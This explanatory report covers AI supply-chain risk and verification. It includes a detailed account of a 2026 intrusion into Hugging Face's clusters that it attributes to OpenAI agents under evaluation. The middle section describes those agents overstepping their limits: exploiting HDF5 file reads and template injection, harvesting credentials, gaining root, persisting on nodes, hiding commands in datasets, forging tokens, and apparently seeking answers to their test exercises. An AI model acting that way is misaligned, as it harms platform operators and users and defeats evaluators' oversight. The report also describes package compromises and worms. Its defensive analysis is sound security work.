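# How compromised datasets, packages and agent tools spread through AI infrastructure, and how a clean supply chain is verified

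## What an AI platform takes in from outside, and the terms used to check it

An AI platform is a service on which people store, train and run machine-learning models. Its operators write only a small share of the code that runs there. Other people supply the rest, along with the datasets, the models and, since AI agents became common, the tools that agents use. Together these make up the platform's supply chain. Both the term and the concern come from manufacturing, where a fault introduced by one supplier ends up in every product that contains the part.

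On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs the main public hub for open models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its processing machines and that the intruder had then harvested cloud and cluster credentials. (According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI said on 21 July that the intruder was OpenAI's own models under evaluation.) Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces, which are applications that users host on the site, while it described its container images and published packages as "verified clean".

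Finding no evidence of compromise is different from verifying that something is clean. The first means that someone searched for traces and found none, so the finding is only as reliable as the search. The second means that someone compared the item with a record or a second copy and saw that they agreed. The company may or may not have chosen its words with this difference in mind. What anyone can check also differs between a dataset and a package, because they are created differently and reach a platform in different ways.

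### One job and everything it brings in

A team that wants to adapt a language model to answer customers' questions might download a dataset of questions and answers, install the packages it needs, start a container, and train the model. It might then run the model as an agent that can look up and change orders.

The dataset comes from an uploader and from the people who wrote and labeled its text, most of whom the team doesn't know. Its files do nothing until they are opened by a *dataset loader*, the code that reads a dataset's files and settings and turns them into records. Some loaders accept instructions along with the data, which was the vulnerability at Hugging Face.

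A *package* is a bundle of code that a tool such as pip (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript) downloads and installs. The tool gets it from a *registry*, a service that stores and hands out packages, images, models or agent tools. PyPI, the Python Package Index, is one. The team types a package name, and the registry supplies the file. SLSA's *Terminology*, part of the industry specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, describes the registry's job as turning a changeable package name into an unchangeable file. An *artifact* is any finished file, such as this one, that someone publishes and others install or run. Since the name can point to a new artifact at any time, the same command may fetch one on Monday and another on Tuesday. If Tuesday's is malicious and the registry removes it that evening, the *exposure window* is the time between its release and its removal, when people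 could download it.

Teams guard against such surprises with a *lock file*, which fixes the exact version of everything they install and often includes a fingerprint of each file. It has to cover *dependencies*, the packages that another package needs and that the installer adds with it. Python's lock file format, pylock.toml, can also record each package's publisher. As snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains, a program can then compare that entry with the publisher listed in the registry, and a mismatch may mean that something bad has happened.

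An AI platform takes in much of its outside code through dependencies. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that covers every role from collecting data to serving a model and includes only projects with documented production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing these to their own dependencies, and so on, gave 11,508 packages. For every line of code in the projects themselves, dependencies add nearly four more, written by people the operator didn't choose. A single job won't use the whole stack, so the team running it will have a shorter list. But the count is also incomplete, because it covers only direct dependencies for C and C++ parts and omits GPU drivers, which load only when a program runs.

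The job runs inside a container, which starts from a *container image*, a packed file system built in layers that holds all a program needs. The team seldom makes the bottom layers itself, and may well start with a base image from the chip maker NVIDIA that already contains the system libraries, the GPU software and a machine-learning framework. When NVIDIA patches that image, the jobs that inherit from it change too. An image's contents come from all its layers, and as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, no single list declares them.

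The model is also an input. It is a large file of numbers, called *weights*, that someone else produced by training and a third party may have modified since. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when the file is loaded. The weights can come with small text files, such as prompt templates, which hold the fixed wording into which a program inserts the user's question. These files affect what the model does, even though they look like mere settings, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) argues for protecting them as strictly as any other component.

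Finally, the agent calls a tool. An *agent tool* is anything an AI agent can call or load to act. Some tools are *skills*, folders of instructions and scripts. Others are *MCP servers*, programs that offer functions through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. The model picks a tool by its description, so even a short description written by an outsider can sway the choice. A tool may also bring in other material. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) records an industry meeting in September 2025 where participants were uneasy about tools that pull code out of internal repositories, or even out of documents. They thought such tools widen the supply chain in ways that are hard to see and manage.

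In March 2026 the cyber security agencies of eight countries issued joint guidance with an even longer list. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) publishes the guidance as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. Besides data, models and software, it covers infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. For the team in the example, these would be the rented GPUs, with their drivers and firmware, and the cloud company that rents them out.

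### What each input can reach

A *credential* is a password, key or token that gives a person or program access to a system. Code normally runs with the rights of the account that started it, so it can read whatever that account can read, including credentials. According to the software company Elastic, the local files on the Hugging Face machine that processed the dataset included secrets from the program's environment. Even a forty-line package has an administrator's rights when an administrator installs it, so the origin of an input matters much more than its size.

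| Input | Who made it | Credentials within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and its settings | The uploader, and everyone whose text or labels it contains | None while the loader treats it purely as data; the processing machine's secrets if the loader runs code from it |
| Packages and dependencies | Maintainers, most of them unknown to the team | Whatever the installing or running account can read, such as cloud keys and registry tokens |
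| Container image | The publisher of the base image, and whoever added layers | Secrets that the platform passes to the container at the start |
| Model file and templates | Whoever trained or modified the model | Those of the program that loads it, if the format can carry code |
| Agent tool | The tool's author, and the operator of any server behind it | The accounts and files that the user has opened to the agent |
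| Build pipeline behind a package or image | The service's operator, and the project that configured it | Rights to publish in registries, sometimes access to production systems |

The *build pipeline* in the last row is the automated service that turns source code into artifacts and publishes them. It belongs to the supplier, and the team never deals with it. It is also an unusually valuable target for attackers. Cesarano and Monperrus note that one pipeline may build container images, publish packages, export models and deploy them. It needs credentials for each of these tasks. Whoever controls it can publish under the supplier's name, and the supplier's customers install the result on machines that hold credentials of their own.

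### Digest, signature and provenance

Before installing a package, the team can compare *digests* to check whether it has the same bytes as the file it meant to get. A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes, here using a method called SHA-256. Any change to the input gives a different digest with overwhelming probability, according to teaching notes from the University of South Australia. In an example from *SHA-256 Hashing Explained*, the word "hello" has a 64-character digest that begins with 2cf24dba. Adding one byte, an exclamation mark, gives a digest that begins with ce06092f, and the rest changes just as thoroughly. A mismatch therefore shows that the files differ, but not by how much.

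A matching digest doesn't prove that a file is safe. A program that steals passwords also has a valid digest, and if an attacker swaps the file on a download page and puts the new file's digest next to it, everyone who checks will see a match. The comparison is useful only against a *trusted copy*, meaning a file or digest that someone has held independently of the suspected source.

A *signature* ties a digest to a named identity. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. On PyPI, the identity can be an automated procedure in a particular code repository, according to PyPI's *Introduction* to the feature. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* gives the example of a file named sampleproject-4.0.0.tar.gz with a signature from the repository pypa/sampleproject. A valid signature proves that the file came from that repository unmodified,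 but the user must still decide whether to trust the people who run it. The signature helps with that decision over time, because if the next release comes from pypa/evil-sampleproject or has no signature, the user's software can detect the change and stop.

A build pipeline also has to prove to the registry that it is entitled to publish. It does so with an *identity token*, a short-lived credential that shows which project the pipeline belongs to. PyPI compares the token with the project owners' settings and, if they match, issues a publishing token that expires after 15 minutes. PyPI's main stated reason for using short-lived tokens is that a stolen token of the older kind works until its rightful user notices the theft and revokes it. Fifteen minutes is still enough time for malicious code already inside the pipeline to misuse the token, so PyPI advises owners to treat the right to start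 such a pipeline as if it were the publishing token itself.

*Build provenance* is a signed record of which pipeline built an artifact and from which source. It lets a user catch a file that an attacker built on a laptop and uploaded with a stolen password, because the project's pipeline never made a record for that file. Provenance helps less when an attacker can run code in the pipeline itself. In May 2026 attackers did this in the genuine pipeline of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and published 84 malicious artifacts with valid provenance. The SLSA project commented afterwards that "a signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one." A package's provenance also doesn't cover its dependencies, which SLSA grades separately.

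### Why data is harder to verify than software

Software can be checked against its source code, which people wrote and other people can read. A release record connects a given version of the source with a given artifact. Some builds are *reproducible*, meaning that the same source in the same environment always produces the same bytes. An outsider can then repeat the build and compare digests, and a difference is a sign of tampering. Reviewers sometimes miss malicious lines in the source, and a faithful build carries those lines into the program. But reviewers can still find them by reading the source, because it determines what the program does.

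A dataset can match its record exactly and still be harmful. For example, the uploader of the team's question-and-answer dataset might slip in a few hundred examples in which an odd phrase in the question leads to an answer recommending a fraudulent website. This is called *poisoning*, which means placing examples in training data so that a model trained on them learns behaviour the attacker wants. If the uploader then publishes the dataset with a correct digest and a valid signature, both will pass the team's checks, because nobody has altered the dataset since the uploader finished it. NCSC-NZ says such a check "only verifies integrity against the source", so it does not cover anything done to the data before publication.

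Tracing data to its origin helps less than it does with code, because the origin may be millions of web pages by millions of people. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025) warns against simply assuming that such collections are clean. A careful log of where each item came from and who changed it makes a bad item easier to trace once someone has recognised it as bad, which is a separate task. The harm in the poisoned dataset appears only in what a model learns from the examples together. No line is an instruction to do harm, and any single example might pass for an honest mistake.

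Trained models share this difficulty and add another. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts that people can inspect or regenerate from source, such as container images and scripts, from trained ones, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspecting the file. Retraining a model doesn't verify it either. Small differences in the order in which GPUs add numbers accumulate over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end in different weights. If an outsider repeats the training and gets a different digest, that isn't evidence of tampering, because the digests would differ even without it.

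## How a malicious dataset can run code on a platform

A poisoned dataset does its harm during training, but a dataset can also do harm earlier, when a loader first opens it. This is because the loader follows the uploader's instructions for finding the data, unpacking it and deciding which parts belong together.

### Where reading turns into running

The simplest case is the *loader script*, a small program that an uploader puts beside the data to turn unusual files into a table. Hugging Face's datasets library, a Python package for fetching data from its site, used to run these scripts on the user's own machine. The safeguard was an option named trust_remote_code. When it was off, an error message appeared, which a user pasted in the forum thread *HF auto train dataset load_metric error*. The message advised people to read the script "to avoid malicious use" and then set the option "to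 remove this error". Someone who only wants to clear the error will probably set the option without reading the script.

On a hosted service, nobody reads the script. Hugging Face's dataset viewer shows the first rows of a dataset on its page, so the company's machines have to open what strangers upload. At one point the company turned the viewer off for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it", according to a reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

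Version 4.0.0 of the library dropped support for scripts. A user reported the resulting error in Hugging Face's issue tracker on 20 July 2025, so the change was in use almost a year before the intrusion. A reply in the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003* suggests going back to version 3.6.0 or earlier to avoid the error, but this also brings back the risk of running a malicious script. Some users had good reason to go back. GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, still came with a script when NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that the new version couldn't open it, and the reply was that nobody had yet had time to convert it. Such datasets are usually converted to Parquet, a table format that holds data but no code.

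Dropping scripts also did not address the risk from a dataset's settings, which list the files that make up each part of the dataset, such as the training and test parts. These are normally files in the same repository or web addresses. But if the loader accepts any path, an uploader can enter the path of a file on the machine that does the loading. The loader then reads that file with the operator's permissions and passes the contents on as data, and a viewer shows them to the uploader. This exposes the operator's files without running any foreign code.

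Templates are more dangerous. A template is a text with blanks for a program to fill in. In settings, one line with a counter can replace a thousand nearly identical file entries. Jinja2, a widely used template language for Python, allows whole expressions in the blanks. An expression can use an ordinary object to reach Python's built-in functions, including those that run other programs. Jinja2 has a restricted mode meant to prevent this, but a program that fills in a stranger's template without that mode will run any code the stranger put in it.

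File formats can have the same weaknesses, and a check of the settings won't find them. HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers, has a feature called *external raw storage*, which lets a file describe an array whose numbers are stored in a second file, at a path the first one gives. This spares laboratories from copying terabytes of instrument readings, but it also gives an uploader another way to name a file on someone else's machine. Other formats, such as the Python pickle format used in many older model files, store program objects that the loading software rebuilds by calling functions. An uploader can also try to trigger bugs in the code that parses any complicated format.

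According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, the datasets library removed support for scripts, which could run an uploader's code, and later added support for HDF5 files. An HDF5 file can point the program reading it to other files.

### How the agents got in

Hugging Face prepares data for its dataset viewer with *workers*, programs that open uploaded datasets and keep the first rows ready for display. The workers run under Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes puts containers into units called *pods* and places the pods on machines called *nodes*. A set of nodes managed together is a *cluster*.

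The intruder was a group of OpenAI agents under evaluation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents spent most of the first two days preparing elsewhere. They got inside on 11 July, when they took 7,677 of the actions, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The investigators rebuilt the list of actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine, and matched these with the platform's own records.

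In an early attempt, the agents uploaded settings that told a worker to fetch data from an internal address of the cloud provider. The datasets library blocked the request because it checks remote addresses against a list of permitted ones. On 11 July, the agents instead published a dataset that used HDF5's external raw storage to point at files on the worker itself. The worker opened the files and returned their contents as if they were rows of a table. The contents included the worker's source code and its environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts), which contained production credentials. Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the list of permitted addresses did not apply because reading a local file is not a web request.

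This step worked because the loader accepted the uploader's location for the data without checking it, and because the operators had assumed that only the worker would read the worker's environment.

OpenAI notes in its technical report on the incident that the agents had not yet run any commands on Hugging Face's machines. But they had already gained a lot by reading files. One agent shared a stolen production credential with the others, and another used it in a chain of requests to obtain a working pair of cloud-storage keys. A separate HDF5 trick made a worker return part of its own memory along with the data.

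The second route did run code. It went through fsspec, a Python library that lets programs treat many kinds of storage as if they were folders. An fsspec reference file lists each piece of data by its file, starting position and length. The starting position should be a number, but the agents put a Jinja2 expression there, and the worker evaluated it without Jinja2's restricted mode. Whoever wrote that part of the loader presumably expected templates that calculate a number, but the code accepted any Jinja2 expression.

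The two public accounts of this entry differ on one of the two routes. On 16 July Hugging Face described "two code-execution paths", naming "a remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection in a dataset's configuration. The timeline of 27 July also includes the template injection, but its other route is the HDF5 file read, which ran no code. In the timeline, both routes go through the same loader, which is driven by settings. A reader of the first notice would naturally have thought of a loader script, which the library had refused to run for a year.

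The later account deserves more weight because Hugging Face had spent eleven more days on the logs by then, and OpenAI, which investigated the agents' side, also describes a file read without commands followed by template execution. The first notice may have used "remote code" loosely, or it may have meant the control program that workers later downloaded and ran. On 21 July, *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) still described both entry points as code execution, consistent with the first notice. An operator who relied on that description and audited only for code execution would have left the file-read flaw unfixed.

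### From one worker to several clusters

Once inside a worker, the agents advanced mainly by presenting credentials that the next system accepted.

The agents first needed a way to control the workers. They used a small program that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there. A connection between a Hugging Face worker and a Hugging Face dataset looks like normal traffic. By OpenAI's count, the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

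The agents got their next credentials from the *metadata service*, an internal address where a cloud provider gives each machine its own temporary credentials. This design treats any program on the machine as authorized to act for it, including a pod that is opening a stranger's dataset. With these credentials, the agents could present themselves to Kubernetes as the node running the pod.

When one agent took the same step on a different worker, Kubernetes let it read details of that node and its pod, but not list resources more widely or read stored secrets. Other agents then requested tokens for more accounts, including that of the storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods. According to Hatagale, the driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no policy rejected pods that asked for control of their host. A storage driver has no obvious need to create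 pods across the whole cluster. The agents created a pod containing the node's whole file system, which made them *root*, the administrator with unlimited rights on that machine. noze puts this at 19:53 UTC on 11 July. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives the time from first foothold to root as 4 hours and 53 minutes.

Hatagale reports that the agents then kept copies of their program on eleven nodes and arranged for deleted copies to be restored. OpenAI reports root access on "at least one" node and describes a somewhat different path, through a pod that already had special rights. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's is a lower limit.

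Kubernetes keeps credentials in *secrets*, stored objects that authorised programs can read. One secret held 136 keys, including the credential of a connector, part of an internal service for managing access to the clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for all the clusters it served, and had mistakenly added the connector's account to system:masters, a built-in group whose members can do anything on a cluster. The agents used the credential at 22:43 UTC on 11 July and, according to Hatagale, had full administrator rights on two clusters within one second. Each cluster treated any use of the credential as coming from the connector's service.

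In OpenAI's account, which is again a little narrower, the agents listed about 54 destinations through the connector, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster, and created a privileged pod in another. The accounts agree that the agents went from first running code in a single pod to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The cluster's secrets also included the key Hugging Face uses to sign login tokens. Hugging Face's services accept a token if the signature is valid, so the agents could now forge tokens instead of stealing them. On 12 July, one agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

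In the last step, the agents reached Hugging Face's source code. Network restrictions protected the repositories, but the agents got in with a key to the company's private network that they had found among the harvested credentials. They also controlled a *GitHub App*, an automated account that a company installs on its repositories so that tools can work there. This one could write to repositories and open pull requests, which are proposed changes that await review. The agents downloaded four private repositories and changed one. They then opened a draft pull request, which started the repository's automated pipeline. The pipeline trusted the account enough to run the agents' small network test without anyone approving the change.

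OpenAI says that no merge, release or deployment followed, and that the branch with the change no longer exists. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, a review found no unauthorised commits or branches. These statements are much easier to reconcile if the review covered only what remained in the repositories than if it covered everything that had ever been there. Hugging Face also compared its published images and packages with their expected digests.

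Despite this access, the agents reached little customer content. Hugging Face counts five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two collections of security exercises. The company believes the agents were looking for solutions to the exercises on which OpenAI was testing them. The count excludes the search records that the agents read on the dataset server, the internal credentials and the four repositories. It also reflects the agents' aim more than the strength of the defences, since an intruder with the same rights and a broader aim could have taken much more.

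### What each fix would have stopped

Most of these weaknesses were ordinary. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own lesson that machine speed "makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing, but an attacker that can keep trying after so many failures will eventually find a role with too many permissions.

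According to Forkast, Hugging Face closed both paths in the loader, blocked pods from accessing the metadata service, replaced its credentials, rebuilt the affected cluster and gave the connector separate credentials for each cluster. It also announced stricter rules on which pods may start.

To block this particular way in, a loader must both treat templates in data fields as plain text and refuse references to files outside the dataset. A ban on remote code in the narrow sense, like the one introduced in version 4.0.0 of the library, would have stopped neither route. Parsers also have bugs that no rule about settings will catch, as the leak of part of a worker's memory showed.

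Isolating workers therefore probably matters more than any single fix to the loader. Chizhik says that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment and needs the same controls as for a machine that builds software. In practice, this means keeping credentials out of the worker. A separate program can use them to fetch private datasets and store the results, giving the worker only the files and accepting only a table back. If Hugging Face's workers had been set up this way, the file read would have returned an environment without secrets, and the template code would have had access to one dataset and little else. The operator should also discard the worker after each dataset, because a bug that leaks the worker's memory could otherwise expose the previous customer's rows.

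An isolated worker also needs tight limits on its network connections. A rule that let workers contact only Hugging Face would not have blocked the agents' commands, because the agents sent them through datasets hosted there. A worker that receives its files from another program needs no outside connection. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July mentions "additional guardrails" on its clusters but does not state whether the workers still hold credentials.

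Blocking the metadata service would have kept the agents from getting the node's identity and using it to gain root access in the way Hatagale describes. It might not have protected the connector. According to OpenAI, the agents read the connector's credential with a token from the compromised worker's own Kubernetes account. If that is right, the worker could reach the most powerful credential in the incident without the node's identity, and the fix would have been to remove the worker account's permission to read that credential.

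Narrow roles limit what an intruder can do with a stolen credential, though they don't keep the intruder out. The incident provides some evidence that they work. The agent with only a node's credentials got no further, and Hatagale reports that the cloud provider's permission system denied every attempt to make a real change to the cloud account. Denying the storage driver the right to create pods would have blocked one path to root, as would a policy against privileged pods. Separate credentials would have limited the loss of the connector to one cluster, although membership of system:masters would still have given the intruder full control of that cluster. Hatagale recommends keeping the signing key in a service that signs on request and never releases the key. An intruder could still request signatures, but only while inside the system.

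Replacing stolen credentials only helps if the operator knows which ones were stolen. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they sent out, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out the scrambling key. Replacing only the credentials from the first search would have left the other three quarters usable, which is a good reason to replace credentials more broadly, as Hugging Face began doing as a precaution.

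## How a compromised package spreads, and how to find the systems that received it

At Hugging Face, stolen credentials gave access to more of the company's own systems. A stolen credential for publishing a package gives wider access, because its holder can put code on the machines of everyone who installs that package. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP stole credentials from one software project after another and used them to attack the next. On 24 March the group reached LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI companies use to connect to models. Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members of the group (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

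### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their build pipelines, which sometimes also hold the passwords for publishing the finished software. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February. The attackers used a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline on GitHub, which hosts its source code, to steal an access token with broad permissions. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but it missed some and didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. Mondoo (2026) notes that an attacker whose token still worked could have used it to read the new credentials as they were added.

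On 19 March the attackers used the access they had kept to start the project's own release automation, which published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. They also altered trivy-action and setup-trivy, two ready-made steps that other projects call from their pipelines. A project usually refers to such a step by a *tag*, a version label that the step's owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to their own code, so projects that had requested the same version for years received the malicious code on their next run. The change was hard to spot because the attackers had copied the authors, dates and descriptions of the original changes, and because the malicious code ran before the real scan, which then gave its usual results.

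*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), reports that LiteLLM's pipeline picked up the compromised scanner because it didn't fix Trivy's version and took the newest one. All the pipeline's steps also shared one environment, which held permanent passwords for publishing to PyPI and to container image registries. The scanner could therefore read publishing passwords it didn't need. Running the scan in a separate environment would probably have been enough to stop the attack there, even with the malicious Trivy installed.

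The attackers used the PyPI credential to bypass the pipeline and upload LiteLLM directly to PyPI, version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's source repository, but pip doesn't check for one. The attackers also controlled a GitHub account at LiteLLM. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how they used it to close the public report of the attack and make 70 of the company's private repositories public. On 27 March, two malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services, appeared on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the LiteLLM and Telnyx compromises to a token exposed through Trivy.

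### Why attackers want a gateway

LiteLLM can run as a *gateway*, a server between a company's programs and the models they use. The programs send every request in one format, and the gateway forwards it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another provider under the company's account there. Its database holds a key for each account. The Korean-language post *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) points out that breaching this one server therefore exposes all the keys. Anyone with one of these keys can run models at the victim's expense.

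The March malware collected any credentials it found, from cloud keys to database passwords. On 21 October, an attacker whom nobody has publicly identified published another malicious version, 1.107.0. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), its malware also took the provider keys from the gateway's database. Martin reports that about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

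In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace the October attack to a key that someone at LiteLLM had put into a public repository in May. It was the master key of an internal platform for coding agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.

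After March, LiteLLM had separated its pipeline steps, switched to short-lived publishing tokens and begun to sign its images, according to Penligent (2026). These measures guard against theft of a publishing password. In October, the attacker instead changed what the pipeline built, and the pipeline signed and published the result. LiteLLM normally requires approval from an account tied to a device in its office, but had relaxed the rule that week to release faster. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

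### How installing a package can be enough to run it

Installing LiteLLM 1.82.7 did not by itself run the attackers' code. They had put it in the file for the gateway server, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. A developer who used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models wasn't affected, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*.

Version 1.82.8 added a file whose name ended in .pth. Python reads such files whenever it starts, mainly to find extra package folders, but it also executes certain lines in them. Once 1.82.8 was on a machine, every Python program there started the malware, including programs that had nothing to do with LiteLLM. PyPI and FutureSearch describe the malware as running during installation, while Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes it as running when Python next starts. The difference matters little for tracing the damage,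 because a Python build almost always starts Python again after installing its packages. Python and npm packages can also run code in older ways. A Python package distributed as source code can run its own setup program while pip builds it, and an npm package can name a command to run on installation.

The .pth file also exposed the attack. On 24 March a laptop froze at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents. The malware had started a second Python process, which read the same .pth file and started another, and so on until the machine crashed. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (FutureSearch, 2026) calls this a bug in the malware. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Nobody at FutureSearch had asked for the new version. An MCP server, running as a plugin in an engineer's code editor, depended on LiteLLM and fetched 1.82.8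 six minutes after the upload, according to the timeline published with the engineer's notes (FutureSearch, 2026).

### Packages that republish themselves

TeamPCP used stolen credentials to move from Trivy to LiteLLM, but malware can also do this automatically. A program that copies itself to new victims is a *worm*. The best-known worms that spread using stolen credentials are called Shai-Hulud, after one that began to spread through npm in September 2025. TeamPCP released a similar worm on npm between 20 and 22 March 2026, and Datadog describes how it worked.

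On an infected machine, the worm looked for npm publishing tokens. For each token, it looked up which packages the owner could publish and added itself to them. It then raised the last part of each version number and published the packages with their original descriptions, so that their pages looked the same. Many npm projects automatically accept a small increase in the version number, so their next build would install the infected package. If their machines held publishing tokens, the worm could start again from there. The number of infected packages keeps growing as long as each one leads, on average, to more than one other. Datadog lists 28 affected packages from one publisher, EmilGroup, and 16 from another, OpenGov.

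A worm called Mini Shai-Hulud followed on 11 May. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack reports that the worm put malicious versions of over 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM was not affected because its code contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the package. Short-lived publishing tokens give a worm less to steal from a developer's laptop, but the TanStack attack that month came from inside the pipeline.

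If a package is infected with a worm, a company that received it may have passed the infection on under its own name. The company therefore has to check everything it published after the infection, as well as everything it installed.

### The damage to AI companies

The best-known victim of the March attack is Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed the breach to Fortune (2026). It said in a statement, reported in The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, that it was one of thousands of firms affected.

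What the intruders took is less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ published a sample of data that it said came from Mercor, including Slack messages and support tickets. When SC Media published *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, it was unclear how the group got the data or whether it came from TeamPCP's theft. Fortune also mentions reports, which it calls unconfirmed, that the intruders may have accessed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

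Mercor's customers acted before the facts were certain. Meta paused its work with the company, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), citing WIRED. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and that a class action covers more than 40,000 people. FutureSearch, by contrast, reported minimal damage and no leak of user data.

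Nobody has a firm count of the victims. In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the March attack had affected 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines, and named Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Salesforce as potentially among them. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's warning that these figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent checking. Sources also disagree on the unit. SC Media counts pipelines, while SOCRadar (2026) counts about 434,000 pipeline files, and one pipeline can have several files. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the October attack when Martin wrote on 26 October.

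### Fixing the exposure window

A company needs to know which hours to search before it can tell whether it was affected. Published figures for how long the compromised March versions of LiteLLM were available range from 40 minutes to about three hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available from 10:39 UTC for "about 40 minutes", until PyPI quarantined them, which stops downloads. FutureSearch counts 46 minutes, with the quarantine at 11:25. PyPI counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours, with the quarantine at around 13:38, a time Integrity360 (2026) also gives.

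The shorter figures are almost certainly wrong. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is 11:58 if it counts from the first malicious version, and Integrity360 dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48. PyPI is very unlikely to have quarantined the package at 11:25, before anyone had reported it. Counting from the first upload, PyPI's figure puts the quarantine at about 13:11, and PyPI is in the best position to know because it runs the registry. The 13:38 in the other two accounts remains unexplained. Investigators don't need to settle the exact time before they search, because checking too many hours takes little extra work, while checking too few can miss an infected machine. LiteLLM advises checking everything installed up to 16:00, by which time the files were no longer on PyPI.

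PyPI's download count is larger than FutureSearch's mainly because it covers more than three times as long. FutureSearch used PyPI's public download logs and found 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in a 46-minute window, or about 1,020 a minute. PyPI reports over 119,000 downloads during the whole 152-minute attack, or about 780 a minute. Neither count measures the number of victims, because a company's build service may download the same file a hundred times in a day, and a single download can end up in an image that runs on a thousand machines.

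A malicious artifact has a separate exposure window in each place that offers it, because different people have to remove it. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gives a window of over three days for Trivy's images on Docker Hub and less than three and a half hours for the program itself. The Docker Hub window was so long partly because the attackers got back into Aqua Security's systems and published two more malicious images on 22 March.

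| Compromised artifact | When it was available (UTC) | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy program 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22–21:42 | 3 h 20 min | Aqua Security |
| Pipeline step trivy-action | 19 March, 17:43, to 20 March, 05:40 | 11 h 57 min | Aqua Security |
| Trivy images on Docker Hub | 19 March, 18:24, to 23 March, 01:36 | 3 days 7 h | Docker |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI | 24 March, 10:39 to about 13:11 | 2 h 32 min | PyPI |
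| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 on PyPI | 27 March | 3 h 42 min | PyPI |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 21 October, 11:39–13:23 | 1 h 44 min | *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* |
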